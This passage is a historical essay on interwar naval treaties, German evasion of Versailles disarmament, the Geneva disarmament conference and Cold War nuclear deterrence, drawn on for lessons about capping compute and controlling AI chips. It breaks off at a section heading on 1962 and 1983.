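Commentators still use 1914 to warn about war between today's great powers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914* (November 2026), James Lindsay draws on an interview with the historian Odd Arne Westad. Both see similarities between the two periods in the spread of economic and political power to new countries and in rising nationalism. Lindsay adds that events may move even faster now that AI is putting some decisions beyond human reach.

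Lindsay also says that wars can begin without leaders choosing them. This is only partly true of 1914. As Hamilton points out in *War Planning*, a small group of leaders in each country decided on war. Few of them wanted the war they got, but several knowingly risked a general war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rethinking the “Lessons” of the First World War* (2018) warns that people often look to history for lessons that confirm what they already believe, and gives the popular picture of incompetent "sleepwalkers" as an example.

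Westad's main advice, to end small conflicts before they spread, makes sense whether the war was accidental or intended. A preventive war would have looked attractive to Germany only until about 1917, so settling the Serbian crisis peacefully, as in 1913, would have used up some of that time. But the deadline also made German leaders less willing to settle.

Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applies Christensen and Snyder's theory to America's allies in Asia, and expects the rivalry between the United States and China to leave them less room to hedge. The theory predicts that such alliances would tighten further if governments came to believe that military AI favoured the attacker, even if that belief was as mistaken as Foch's.

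## The interwar naval treaties: limiting fleets by ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty stopped a battleship race that was already under way. In November 1921 the United States proposed a ten-year naval holiday, and within three months the five main naval powers had signed the treaty, which included one. Churchill had earlier proposed a one-year holiday, but Germany never took it up.

German crews had sunk most of their own fleet in 1919, but by then the winners of the war were competing with each other. The United States was building 16 battleships and battlecruisers under a 1916 programme. Japan wanted an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, none more than eight years old. Japan's naval budget grew nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921, according to *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022). Britain had ordered four very large ships in a year when its economy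 shrank by almost a tenth.

### Hughes's offer

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in Washington on 12 November 1921. He surprised the delegates, who expected a speech of welcome, by reading out a plan listing, mostly by name, the capital ships for each of the three leading navies to give up. In the speech, printed in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Hughes took each navy's existing strength as the starting point, counted ships under construction, and measured everything in tons.

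Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) compares the offer with what the powers finally agreed to give up:

| Country | New ships in the offer | Old ships in the offer | Tons in the offer | Tons in the final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 846,000 | 771,000 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 449,000 | 415,000 |

Japan would also drop eight ships that it had planned but not started. The Spectator (1921) put the total at 66 ships, which matches the table if we exclude the four new British ships, on which work had hardly begun.

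The United States offered to give up the most. It had already spent more than $330 million on its 15 new ships, and some were over 80 per cent complete.

The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited capital ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The first three limits are the origin of the 5:5:3 ratio. Hughes had proposed 500,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, and some accounts still give those figures as the treaty's. The limits rose by 5 per cent because Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had just finished. In return, the United States completed two more ships and Britain built two.

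No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Apart from the agreed exceptions, no signatory could begin building one for ten years. Signatories had six months to strip the guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments from the condemned ships, and another year to finish scrapping them. They could not sell or give warships to a foreign navy.

### The three-sided bargain

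A deal among three rivals is harder than a deal between two, because any two may worry about what the third will do. In *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, Maurer and Maurer (2023) partly attribute the success of the 1922 negotiations to domestic politics. Senator William Borah had pushed President Harding into calling the conference, British newspapers were attacking warship spending as waste, and Japan's prime minister wanted the savings.

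Their other explanation is fear of American industry. Austen Chamberlain, the British finance minister, thought the United States would win a naval race because of its greater resources. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, said of such a race that "we are simply not up to it". Harding told a journalist privately that if the others refused, the United States would build.

The threat was weaker than it sounded, since Congress did not want to pay for the ships. But a British or Japanese refusal might have changed its mind. The United States therefore gave up ships it might never have finished in exchange for its rivals giving up some of theirs. Britain lost its traditional lead but gained a promise of equality from a country that could have overtaken it.

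Japan's acceptance counts against the idea, drawn from the Baruch Plan, that rivals will refuse limits that freeze one side's lead. Katō agreed to a permanent inferiority of 40 per cent to Britain and the United States. He told colleagues that the ratio was to Japan's advantage because it bound both countries, which could otherwise pull much further ahead. A lagging state may accept a freeze if it expects the gap to widen. The Soviet Union had no such reason in 1946, when it was working on a bomb and expected to catch up.

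### Fortifications and decrypts

Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of American strength, not 60. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from 1936, quotes the minutes of a private meeting in December 1921. Katō asked Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, how he could justify the lower figure to his people. He said that news of American fortifications in the Pacific always caused alarm in Japan, so it would help if the United States agreed not to add to them in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii.

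Article XIX of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty banned new bases and fortifications, larger repair yards and stronger coast defences on most American, British and Japanese islands in the western Pacific. The ban did not cover Hawaii or Singapore, where Britain later built a large base.

The clause mattered because a fleet loses strength with distance from its bases. Warships need fuel and dockyards, and an American fleet fighting near Japan would have had neither close at hand. If the Americans had ten ships and Japan had six, and the lack of a nearby dockyard kept just one American ship in seven out of action, Japan would have 70 per cent of the American strength in the area, the ratio its navy had asked for.

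The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* adds that Hughes gave up little he could have used, because he believed Congress would never pay in peacetime for major bases in Guam and the Philippines. The two concessions left each country safe at home and Japan dominant in its own region. China and the Philippines, both in that region, had more reason to worry.

Hughes also knew roughly how far Japan would compromise, because Herbert Yardley's codebreaking office in New York, which posed as a business-code company, was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. According to *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley* (Nedved, 2023), the telegrams showed that Japan would settle for less than its negotiators were demanding.

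*The Black Chamber* (2021), a short history by the US National Security Agency, is more reserved about the value of the decrypts. Some translations arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed, though others showed the arguments inside the Japanese government. The decrypts probably helped Hughes hold out for 60 per cent, but they did not make Japan willing to settle. Its naval leaders had told Katō that a successful conference was "absolutely imperative".

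### The race moves to cruisers

Hughes had also proposed limits on the total tonnage of smaller warships. Britain and the United States could each have had 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan 270,000, with separate limits on submarines. The powers could not agree on these limits. The treaty restricted each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build.

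The upper limit on cruiser size quickly became the norm, since no navy wanted smaller cruisers than its rivals had. Costlow cites the historian Sadao Asada, who found that Japan led in designing heavy cruisers and meant them as substitutes for the battleships it could not build.

Britain, Japan and the United States met at Geneva in 1927 to close the gap. Britain wanted many cruisers to protect its trade routes and preferred most of them to be small. The United States had few overseas bases, so it wanted big ships with a long range. *From 1 June to 1 July* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1927) records that the Americans would neither give up the 10,000-ton cruiser nor let Britain have a larger total. The conference failed. *Disarmament in Perspective* (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1968), a study of interwar agreements, reports that people at the time joked that admirals had too much stake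 in navies to negotiate cuts to them.

The three governments did better in London in 1930, when politicians had more control of the talks. They set ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan got equality in submarines and about 70 per cent of American tonnage in destroyers and light cruisers, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The powers also extended the capital-ship holiday by giving up their right to begin replacing those ships between 1931 and 1936 (Article 1, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, NavWeaps).

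The London treaty made the ratio far more divisive in Japan. When Japan accepted 60 per cent in Washington, a senior officer, Katō Kanji, had wept and declared that war with America had begun. By the 1930s much of the public agreed with him that the ratio was an insult, a way for the British and Americans to assert their superiority. The prime minister who had pushed the London treaty through died in 1931 of wounds he suffered when a nationalist shot him.

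### Counting ships without inspectors

The naval treaties had no inspectors. Governments had to tell each other when they began and finished a replacement ship, and how large it was. Otherwise they relied on press reports and on their naval attachés, the officers posted to embassies abroad.

This was enough for battleships. The three leading navies kept about 50 between them, a new one took years to build, and few shipyards were big enough. The holiday made checking easier still, because almost any new keel would have been a violation. Munson writes in *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922* that American naval intelligence had admitted before the conference that it could not tell how many ships Japan was building, but that counting the Japanese fleet became straightforward afterwards.

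Weighing ships was much harder. Weapons and Warfare describes how Japan's naval staff approved additions to the *Myōkō* class of heavy cruisers, knowing that the design was already at the treaty limit. The first ship to enter service weighed about 11,250 tons, some 12 per cent over the limit. Japan officially listed the later *Mogami* class at 8,500 tons. Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an American recognition sheet, estimated 14,000, although part of the difference came from rebuilding after the treaties had ended.

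These cases contradict the 1968 study, which concluded that the signatories appeared to have honoured the naval treaties. Its conclusion holds better for the number of ships than for their size. An extra 1,250 tons made a cruiser somewhat better, but it could not overturn the balance between fleets as a hidden battleship might have.

Americans also suspected Japan of fortifying its Pacific islands, which it did not let foreign naval officers inspect. The 1968 study reports that Japanese records did not support this suspicion. Without inspectors, Japan could not easily have proved its innocence even if it had wanted to.

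The same study found that states complied better with agreements they had negotiated than with ones imposed on them, such as the disarmament of Germany, even though that had inspectors. This may be because governments agree only to limits they can tolerate. By the late 1930s Japan no longer accepted any limits, and it hid much about the size and guns of its new battleships.

### Aircraft carriers

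Hughes did not try to limit naval aircraft, because a country could easily adapt civilian aircraft for naval use. The treaty did limit the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, to 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 81,000 for Japan. These limits were well above the 80,000 and 48,000 tons Hughes had proposed. The treaty also classed all existing carriers as experimental so that their owners could replace them at any time.

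The treaty also let each power save money by converting two capital ships due to be scrapped into carriers. Japan eventually converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, both of which were on Hughes's list for scrapping. Both were among the six carriers that launched the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

The 5:3 ratio had been a fair measure of naval strength in 1922, when most admirals expected battleships to decide a war. By 1941 it was a poor guide to who would win, because carrier aircraft could sink ships more than 200 miles away, while a battleship's guns could reach only about 20 miles. The American Pacific Fleet had more battleships than the Japanese force that attacked it at Pearl Harbor, but only three carriers, all of them away from the harbour during the attack.

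The negotiators foresaw that technology might cause trouble, so Article XXI of the treaty required a conference after eight years to consider scientific developments. But in 1930 the governments were still mainly arguing about cruisers, and nobody could yet show what carriers would do in a war.

### Japan's withdrawal

Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 and wanted to act without interference in the rest of China. Its naval leaders also came to think that American industry mattered less than Katō Tomosaburō had believed, because the United States did not seem willing to use it. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the treaty. Under Article XXIII, one country's notice ended the treaty for everyone, so the limits expired at the end of 1936.

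Britain then suggested keeping the ban on fortifications as a separate agreement. American officials refused. Norman Davis, who led their discussion, said the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific in return for political stability and had got extreme instability instead.

The United States was slow to use its new freedom. Even in 1936, according to Arms Control Wonk, American plans did not aim to reach treaty strength until 1942. When Congress finally ordered a huge fleet, Japan had a reason to fight before it was built. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 warned that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan would then have to surrender without a fight. German leaders had reasoned similarly about the Russian army in 1914.

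### Restraint, truce or handicap?

O'Brien (2017), in *The Washington Treaty era, 1919–1936*, considers the treaties a useful but limited restraint that could not stop aggression on its own. Costlow argues that they did real damage by pushing competition into other types of ships and discouraging Britain and the United States from rearming, which helped create the opportunity that Japan took in 1941.

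The American record weakens Costlow's argument. The United States did not build up to its treaty limits, and Munson reports that the ratio of ships built by Britain, the United States and Japan ended up closer to 5:4:3. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, later blamed this on Congress and the president, who had public support, rather than on the treaty. Costlow himself says arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. If so, the treaty was not much to blame for a small navy that Congress wanted anyway.

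His argument about expectations is better. Congress hesitated to pay for new ships that the next conference might scrap, and the British navy found it hard to ask for more carriers while politicians were hoping for deeper cuts. The treaties caused those effects, but they cannot explain why the United States and Britain remained slow to rearm after Japan announced it was leaving the treaty system.

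The treaties amounted to a truce. They saved all three countries a lot of money for more than a decade, and they lasted as long as Japan preferred the ratio to an arms race. The two-year notice period was supposed to protect the other two countries when Japan changed its mind, but they wasted most of it.

Maurer and Maurer conclude that rivals agree to limits when they fear American power, so the United States should strengthen its forces first and negotiate later. They have China's and Russia's nuclear weapons in mind. Fear did help in 1921, but they leave out the fortification clause. Katō needed a concession he could show at home, and a larger American building programme would not have given him one.

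### Capping compute

Proposals to limit AI by capping compute use the treaty's basic method of restricting something physical that stands for military strength. A cap could apply to the processing used to train any one model, like the 35,000-ton limit on a ship, or to all the AI chips in a country, like the national ceilings on tonnage.

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, explain the attraction of restricting hardware. A government could change a weapon's software as soon as inspectors had left, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. Chip controls could tolerate some smuggling because a violator would need so many chips. A few countries also dominate key stages of chip production.

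The main restrictions they describe are the export controls that the United States has used since October 2022 to try to keep advanced chips from China. The most important difference from the Washington treaty is that these controls do not limit the United States itself, whereas Hughes opened the treaty negotiations by offering to scrap American ships.

A mutual cap on chips would need a starting point. Hughes used existing tonnage, which every navy roughly knew. Governments would first have to agree on how many chips each country had, including those held by private companies.

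A limit on compute would also need frequent revision. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If that pace held for military AI, then by the end of a ten-year holiday a given amount of compute would do what took about 10,000 times as much at the start. Even over a two-year notice period, the gain would be about sixfold. Designs for 35,000-ton battleships also improved over time, but far more slowly.

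A limit on training would probably shift competition elsewhere, as the limits on battleships shifted it to cruisers. Running a trained model takes much less compute than training it, so a state could comply with the limit and still deploy its model widely. It could also steal a finished model. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that export controls on chips may need matching controls on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

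Given his reason for leaving out aircraft, Hughes would also have seen a difficulty in limiting AI chips, because most are civilian and companies buy them to make money. Battleships earned nothing, so finance ministers in all three countries were glad to be rid of them. A government that agreed to cap compute would give up tax revenue and economic growth as well as weapons, and its own companies would press it to refuse.

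A country that accepted the smaller share would also want a limit like Article XIX on how its rival could use the larger one. The rival might have to keep certain AI-guided weapons out of range of that country's territory. Other states could see where such weapons were, but they would have more trouble checking what software the weapons ran.

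## German disarmament and the Geneva conference: when limits are not enforced

Japan left the naval treaties openly, after giving two years' notice, whereas Germany began evading the Treaty of Versailles almost as soon as it came into force in January 1920. The victorious Allies had written the treaty's military limits without German negotiators and did not accept the same limits themselves.

### The limits and the inspectors

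The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 long-service volunteers and abolished its General Staff. Germany could have no air force, tanks, submarines or poison gas, and it had to keep troops out of the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium. Its navy could keep six battleships, and any replacement could be no more than 10,000 tons.

The limit of 100,000 men on the German army came partly from a trade among the Allies. According to Tanner's *From Versailles to Baghdad* (1992), Britain wanted Germany to have a volunteer army and France wanted it to have conscripts, since each feared a precedent for its own forces. France accepted a volunteer army in return for a smaller one. The Allies had first considered 400,000 men. The French commander, Marshal Foch, also wanted to control German military spending, but the Allies dropped the proposal. Germany later invested heavily in military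 research.

About 400 Allied officers supervised the disarmament. They could go anywhere in Germany at any time, and their teams made more than 33,000 visits. They paid informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of any hidden weapons, with money the German government had to supply. By May 1922 Germany had destroyed nearly six million rifles, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft.

Nobody could say exactly how much war material Germany had left. The Treaty of Versailles came into force 14 months after the fighting ended, so the inspectors had no count of what Germany had started with. The treaty also failed to define "war material". According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, one British general on the commission asked whether a field kitchen counted, and another pointed out that factories used practically the same machines to make sporting and military rifles.

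In 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. Germany stopped cooperating, and inspections practically ceased for almost two years. According to Tanner's figures, a general inspection in 1924–25 found that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases.

The last Allied inspectors left Germany on 31 January 1927, although the Allies knew Germany was still violating the disarmament terms. Relations had improved since the Locarno agreements of 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders and the demilitarised Rhineland. The League of Nations inherited the right to investigate Germany but never used it.

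### Training abroad and civilian firms

The Soviet Union wanted German military technology, and the German army wanted somewhere to train in secret. German pilots practised at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, and tank crews at a school called Kama, near Kazan. The aircraft maker Junkers agreed in 1922 to build planes in the Soviet Union. The German navy subsidised a design office in The Hague to keep up with submarine technology, and according to Tanner, submarine crews trained in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland.

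Civilian industry preserved other skills. The army used tractors as stand-ins for light tanks and made working arrangements with trucking firms. Lufthansa, founded in 1926, gave Germany experienced pilots and managers, and its director, Erhard Milch, helped build the new air force after 1933. In one exercise, a British officer saw anti-tank guns with wooden barrels on steel carriages and thought the army could fit real barrels within a few hours.

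All this gave Germany expertise but not much of an army. In 1927 the army's commander told the cabinet that the existing ammunition would last for one day of battle. In 1931 the army had ten tanks and 70 aircraft. France had kept over 350,000 soldiers in Europe in 1929. Tanner thinks the secret research and testing mattered more than the extra soldiers, because that work kept Germany from falling behind technically. Hitler could expand the army faster because the designs already existed.

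### What the Allies knew

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study compared the Allied reports with captured German documents and concluded that the inspectors had missed details but no significant violation. After the inspectors left in 1927, military attachés and other intelligence sources detected violations about as well, and Germany did not speed up its cheating. The study acknowledges that treaty violators may not leave documents for historians to find.

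Some violations were easy to detect. British officers found a section called "Generalstab" in the army ministry's telephone directory, although the treaty had abolished the General Staff. In December 1926 German Social Democrats told the *Manchester Guardian* about Germany's arms work in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government confirmed it. The Allies withdrew the inspectors despite this evidence.

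Time's *Momentous Transition* reported that Foch had announced full German compliance, but called this untrue. According to *Germany's Obligations*, a newspaper article of November 1933, the commission's final report described hidden arms, militarised police and new fortifications. By then the report had been in the League's archives for more than six years, as Anthony Eden, a British minister, confirmed in Hansard (1933).

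The Allies were worse at judging how much military strength Germany had gained from the violations. In October 1933 French generals put the German army at 140,000 men, close to later estimates. But in February 1934 Marshal Pétain told his government that Germany had 840,000 trained men, a figure that included Nazi paramilitaries with little training and few heavy weapons. French leaders who believed such figures had less reason to think they could enforce the treaty easily.

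### Why enforcement stopped

Pressure had worked in the early years. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, and Germany met most of the remaining terms by the autumn. In 1925 the Allies kept troops around Cologne past the withdrawal date, and that October the arms maker Krupp finally began demolishing its great gun works. But this pressure depended on having troops in Germany, and the last of them left in 1930.

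Britain and France had also disagreed from the start about why Germany was not complying. At a meeting in April 1920 the British prime minister, Lloyd George, said he believed the German government was sincere but struggling. The French premier, Millerand, thought it was lying. Britain therefore favoured patience and direct talks, and France favoured occupying more territory.

In August 1933 France sent Britain a dossier on German rearmament and asked for comments. The British War Office agreed with about 90 per cent of it, but the Foreign Office put off replying for months because it did not want to disrupt disarmament talks. It also said its own evidence came from secret sources and could not serve as public proof. When France prepared to take the case to the League, Britain warned of "a direct conflict between our two countries", and France apparently gave up.

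Spies may find as much as inspectors do, but a government can openly use an inspector's report to justify a penalty, so inspectors would have removed Britain's excuse about secret sources. Britain would probably have found another reason to refuse, though, since its main aim was to keep the talks going.

### The Geneva conference

The Allies had described German disarmament as a step toward "a general limitation of armaments of all nations". A League commission spent years preparing for that general limitation and had trouble deciding what to count. As Ford recounts in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (2021), some delegates wanted to measure air power by total engine horsepower, others by how much weight the aircraft could lift or by the number of personnel. Each country preferred the measure that suited its own air force.

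The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. Germany demanded equality, which meant the other powers had to disarm to its level or let it rearm. France wanted security first. It had about 42 million people to Germany's 65 million, so equal armies would leave it weaker in a long war unless other countries promised to help. Britain would not promise much more than it had at Locarno. In a memorandum published by the League of Nations (1932), France offered gradual progress toward equality but ruled out German rearmament.

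Germany walked out that summer. It returned in December, after the other powers accepted in principle that it should have equality within a system that would provide security for all. This wording combined the French and German demands without settling which came first. Hitler took power in January 1933 and pulled Germany out of the conference and the League in October. The talks petered out in 1934.

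France may not have been negotiating seriously either. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* reports that French archives support a contemporary's charge that those who wrote the plan presented by the war minister, André Tardieu, "did not mean to disarm at all".

Delegates also tried to ban weapons that were mainly useful for attack. The distinction between offensive and defensive forces, which Jervis later drew, proved hard to write into a treaty. The League of Nations listed proposals to abolish heavy artillery, tanks, bombers and chemical weapons, but an army can use tanks either to invade or to counter-attack an invader. Britain wanted to abolish submarines, which France regarded as a defence for weaker navies. Germany could support most of these bans without disarming further, because Versailles already denied it the weapons.

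### Airliners and bombers

Bombers looked like the best candidates for a ban. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior British minister, told parliament that "the bomber will always get through". According to *World police for world peace* (2009), he spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing all air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

These proposals had to go together, because if every country scrapped its bombers, the one with the best airliners could improvise the strongest bombing force. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) noted that fitting weapons to a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. The fear was reasonable, since Germany later used the Junkers 52, an airliner introduced in 1932, as a bomber.

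France's proposal for an International Civil Air Service, reprinted in *Defining International Aggression*, would have given the League a permanent right to requisition the service's aircraft. Governments would have promised not to seize them, and aircraft makers in different countries would have shared the orders. But many of the planes would have been on national airfields when a war began, which is when a government would have had most reason to break its promise.

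A 1932 League of Nations paper on banning air bombardment listed a milder option. Governments would limit the characteristics of military aircraft and publish details of their civil ones. Only certain civil aircraft that exceeded the limits would come under an international regime. This would have left light aircraft alone, but the large, long-range planes most useful for bombing were also valuable to airlines.

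In February 1933 Eden argued for international control of aviation, according to *Regulation of Aviation*, a newspaper report. The American delegate replied that his country's geography made this neither feasible nor desirable. In May Britain proposed banning all bombing except for police purposes in "outlying regions". The proposal caused an uproar, according to *To Abolish Bombing*, another newspaper report, and delegates asked sarcastically why only remote peoples should enjoy this benefit of civilisation.

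Meanwhile, the trade in aircraft parts went on. Time reported that Britain had sold Germany 80 aircraft engines and had curtly dismissed a French warning that they could power bombers. In June 1935, a member of parliament asked about reviving the plan for civil aviation, which was still before the conference's air committee. Eden replied that doing so would serve no useful purpose without a wider understanding (Hansard, 1935).

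The Geneva conference could not control bombers without also controlling the growing civil aviation industry, and the countries with the most to gain from that industry did not want foreigners running it. A treaty on military AI would face a similar problem with chips and data centres, which also have civilian uses.

### Open rearmament

In late 1933 Hitler secretly decided to triple the army to 300,000 men. He was cautious about revealing the decision, partly because France might have responded by occupying the Saar, a coal-mining region then under League administration. The Saar voted to rejoin Germany in January 1935, and Germany took it back on 1 March. On 9 March Hitler announced that he had an air force, and a week later he brought back conscription and set a new target of 36 divisions, or about 550,000 men.

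In June 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's, including submarines, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned. Britain got a limit on a fleet that Germany was going to build anyway. But it made the deal without France, three months after Germany had openly broken the treaty, so Germany gained by breaking it. In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, and neither Britain nor France tried to remove them.

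Better detection would probably have changed little, because Britain and France did not act on what they already knew. Enforcing the arms limits could have worked for longer than they thought. Hitler's caution over the Saar suggests that he still feared a French response in early 1935, when his army was smaller than France's.

The original bargain helps explain why enforcement failed. Many people in Britain thought it unfair to keep Germany disarmed while other countries kept their weapons, and they were unwilling to risk war to do so. Tanner blames the instability that followed more on the Allies' failure to disarm themselves than on the terms they imposed on Germany. The Allies' failure to disarm cannot have caused the earliest cheating, since German officers began planning rearmament in 1920, before anyone knew whether the Allies would disarm. It did more to weaken the Allies' will to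 punish the cheating.

### Would China treat an AI agreement like Versailles?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, predict that China would sign an AI agreement and then cheat, while American law would make the United States comply. They say the same thing happened under the Treaty of Versailles, when other governments knew of the German violations but lacked the will to act.

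The comparison overlooks that Germany had lost a war and had to accept one-sided limits under threat of invasion. China could refuse to sign, and would presumably insist on limits for the United States too. The German governments of the 1920s broke the arms limits imposed on them but kept the promises they made voluntarily at Locarno.

Germany abandoned even treaties it had consented to once its government had other aims. Hitler broke Locarno in 1936 and renounced his own naval agreement with Britain in 1939. A negotiated AI treaty would therefore be safer than Versailles only as long as China's leaders thought it served their interests.

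Germany was a democracy in the 1920s and had passed its own disarmament laws, yet leading ministers knew about the army's evasions and sometimes helped. The German case therefore does not support the idea that democracies comply and dictatorships cheat. Democracy did make secrets harder to keep, as the Social Democrats' leak showed, and China has no opposition party or free press to expose evasions in this way.

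Dodge and Hochberg would rather have the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and cloud services. Such controls resemble Versailles more than an agreement would, because stronger states impose them on a rival without its consent. Evasion has already begun. Dodge and Hochberg cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to such chips through cloud services.

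The lesson about enforcement is better supported. A treaty needs a penalty that its members will actually use, and the Allies' best one against Germany was to delay leaving the Rhineland. The United States could do something similar by supplying China with chips in stages and stopping if China broke the agreement. That would work only while China needed the chips, and Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of key AI supplies has a half-life of five to ten years.

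## Nuclear deterrence and the Cold War's long peace

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for more than forty years but never openly went to war with each other. From the 1960s, each had a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. German leaders in 1914 thought they might win a war then but would lose one if they waited a few years. No Soviet or American leader could reason that way in 1975, because neither country could expect to survive a war, whether it came then or later.

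### Why attacking first stopped paying

In earlier wars a state usually had to beat its enemy's army before it could threaten the enemy's population. The strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out that nuclear weapons removed this step. As the political scientist James Fearon explains in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a state that is losing on the battlefield can still destroy the winner's cities. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

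An attacker would therefore have to destroy almost every enemy weapon at once. Suppose a state keeps ten missile submarines at sea, and its rival has a 90 per cent chance of sinking any one of them. If the attempts are independent, the rival has only a 35 per cent chance of sinking all ten. Even with a 99 per cent chance against each submarine, there would be about a one in ten chance that at least one survived, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The superpowers also had bombers and land-based missiles, which an attacker would have had to destroy at the same time.

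A government that trusts its forces to survive a first strike also has less reason to fire in a panic. Unlike the German generals of 1914, it can wait to find out whether a warning is real.

Two rivals that both have second-strike forces are in mutual assured destruction, or MAD, but they can still have dangerous crises. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may win if it cares more about what is at stake. Crises are worst when both sides care a great deal, as they did over Berlin and Cuba.

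### The hotline, SALT I and the ABM Treaty

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The "hotline" used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave each side time to translate and think. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were moving in the Mediterranean.

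The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in November 1969 and produced two agreements, known together as SALT I, in May 1972. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country to defend only two areas, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they agreed to reduce this to one area each. Each side used satellites to check what the other was doing.

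Nuclear stability depended on protecting weapons and leaving cities exposed, so a ban on missile defences could strengthen it, even though Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage. Defences too weak to stop a full attack could still make a first strike work. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them builds 400 interceptors that each stop one missile. If its rival attacks with everything, 600 missiles get through. But if the country with interceptors attacks first and destroys 700 of its rival's missiles, it can stop the other 300.

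The interim agreement did less because it limited launchers but not warheads. Both countries responded by fitting several warheads to each missile, much as the navies of the 1920s had moved from battleships to cruisers.

### Rival explanations of the peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the "long peace" in 1986 and gave several reasons for it. A system with two main powers was simple enough for ordinary leaders to manage. The two countries were far apart and depended little on each other's trade, so they had few of the quarrels that neighbours have. Nuclear weapons made their leaders cautious, and satellites made a surprise attack harder to prepare. Both governments also cared more about survival than about spreading their ideologies, and they developed unwritten rules. They avoided fighting each other directly, for example, and the United States did not intervene when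 Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolt of 1956.

Gaddis's list is plausible, but all these causes were present together for most of the Cold War, so it is hard to tell which mattered. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought bipolarity mattered most. Neither superpower needed any ally as badly as Germany had needed Austria-Hungary, so neither had to follow an ally into a war. The Soviet Union could even lose China as an ally and remain secure. Bipolarity and nuclear weapons arrived within a few years of each other, so their effects are difficult to separate. But the great powers have not fought each other since bipolarity ended in 1991, which is some evidence that nuclear weapons mattered more.

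The political scientist John Mueller thinks nuclear weapons were largely irrelevant to the long peace. He argues that developed countries were already giving up major war, much as they had given up duelling. The First World War had discredited it, the Second happened in Europe mainly because of Hitler, and the victors of 1945 had no wish for a third. Mueller sounded more tentative in *Apparent decline of war*, a short 2011 news item that quotes him on how important it would be "if war is really obsolete".

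The Cuban crisis counts against Mueller's argument. In 1962 the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union was catching up. By the reasoning of 1914, this was a good time for a preventive war, and dread of an ordinary war had not been enough to stop Moltke then. But President Kennedy's advisers could not promise that every Soviet weapon would miss, and he chose a naval blockade and a bargain. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States publicly promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

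The peace did not extend to the countries where the superpowers armed opposing sides or sent their own troops. The wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan each killed roughly a million people or more, most of them Koreans, Vietnamese and Afghans. Deterrence may have made some of these wars more likely, because the superpowers dared not fight each other directly but could still compete through proxies.

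### Luck in 1962 and 1983

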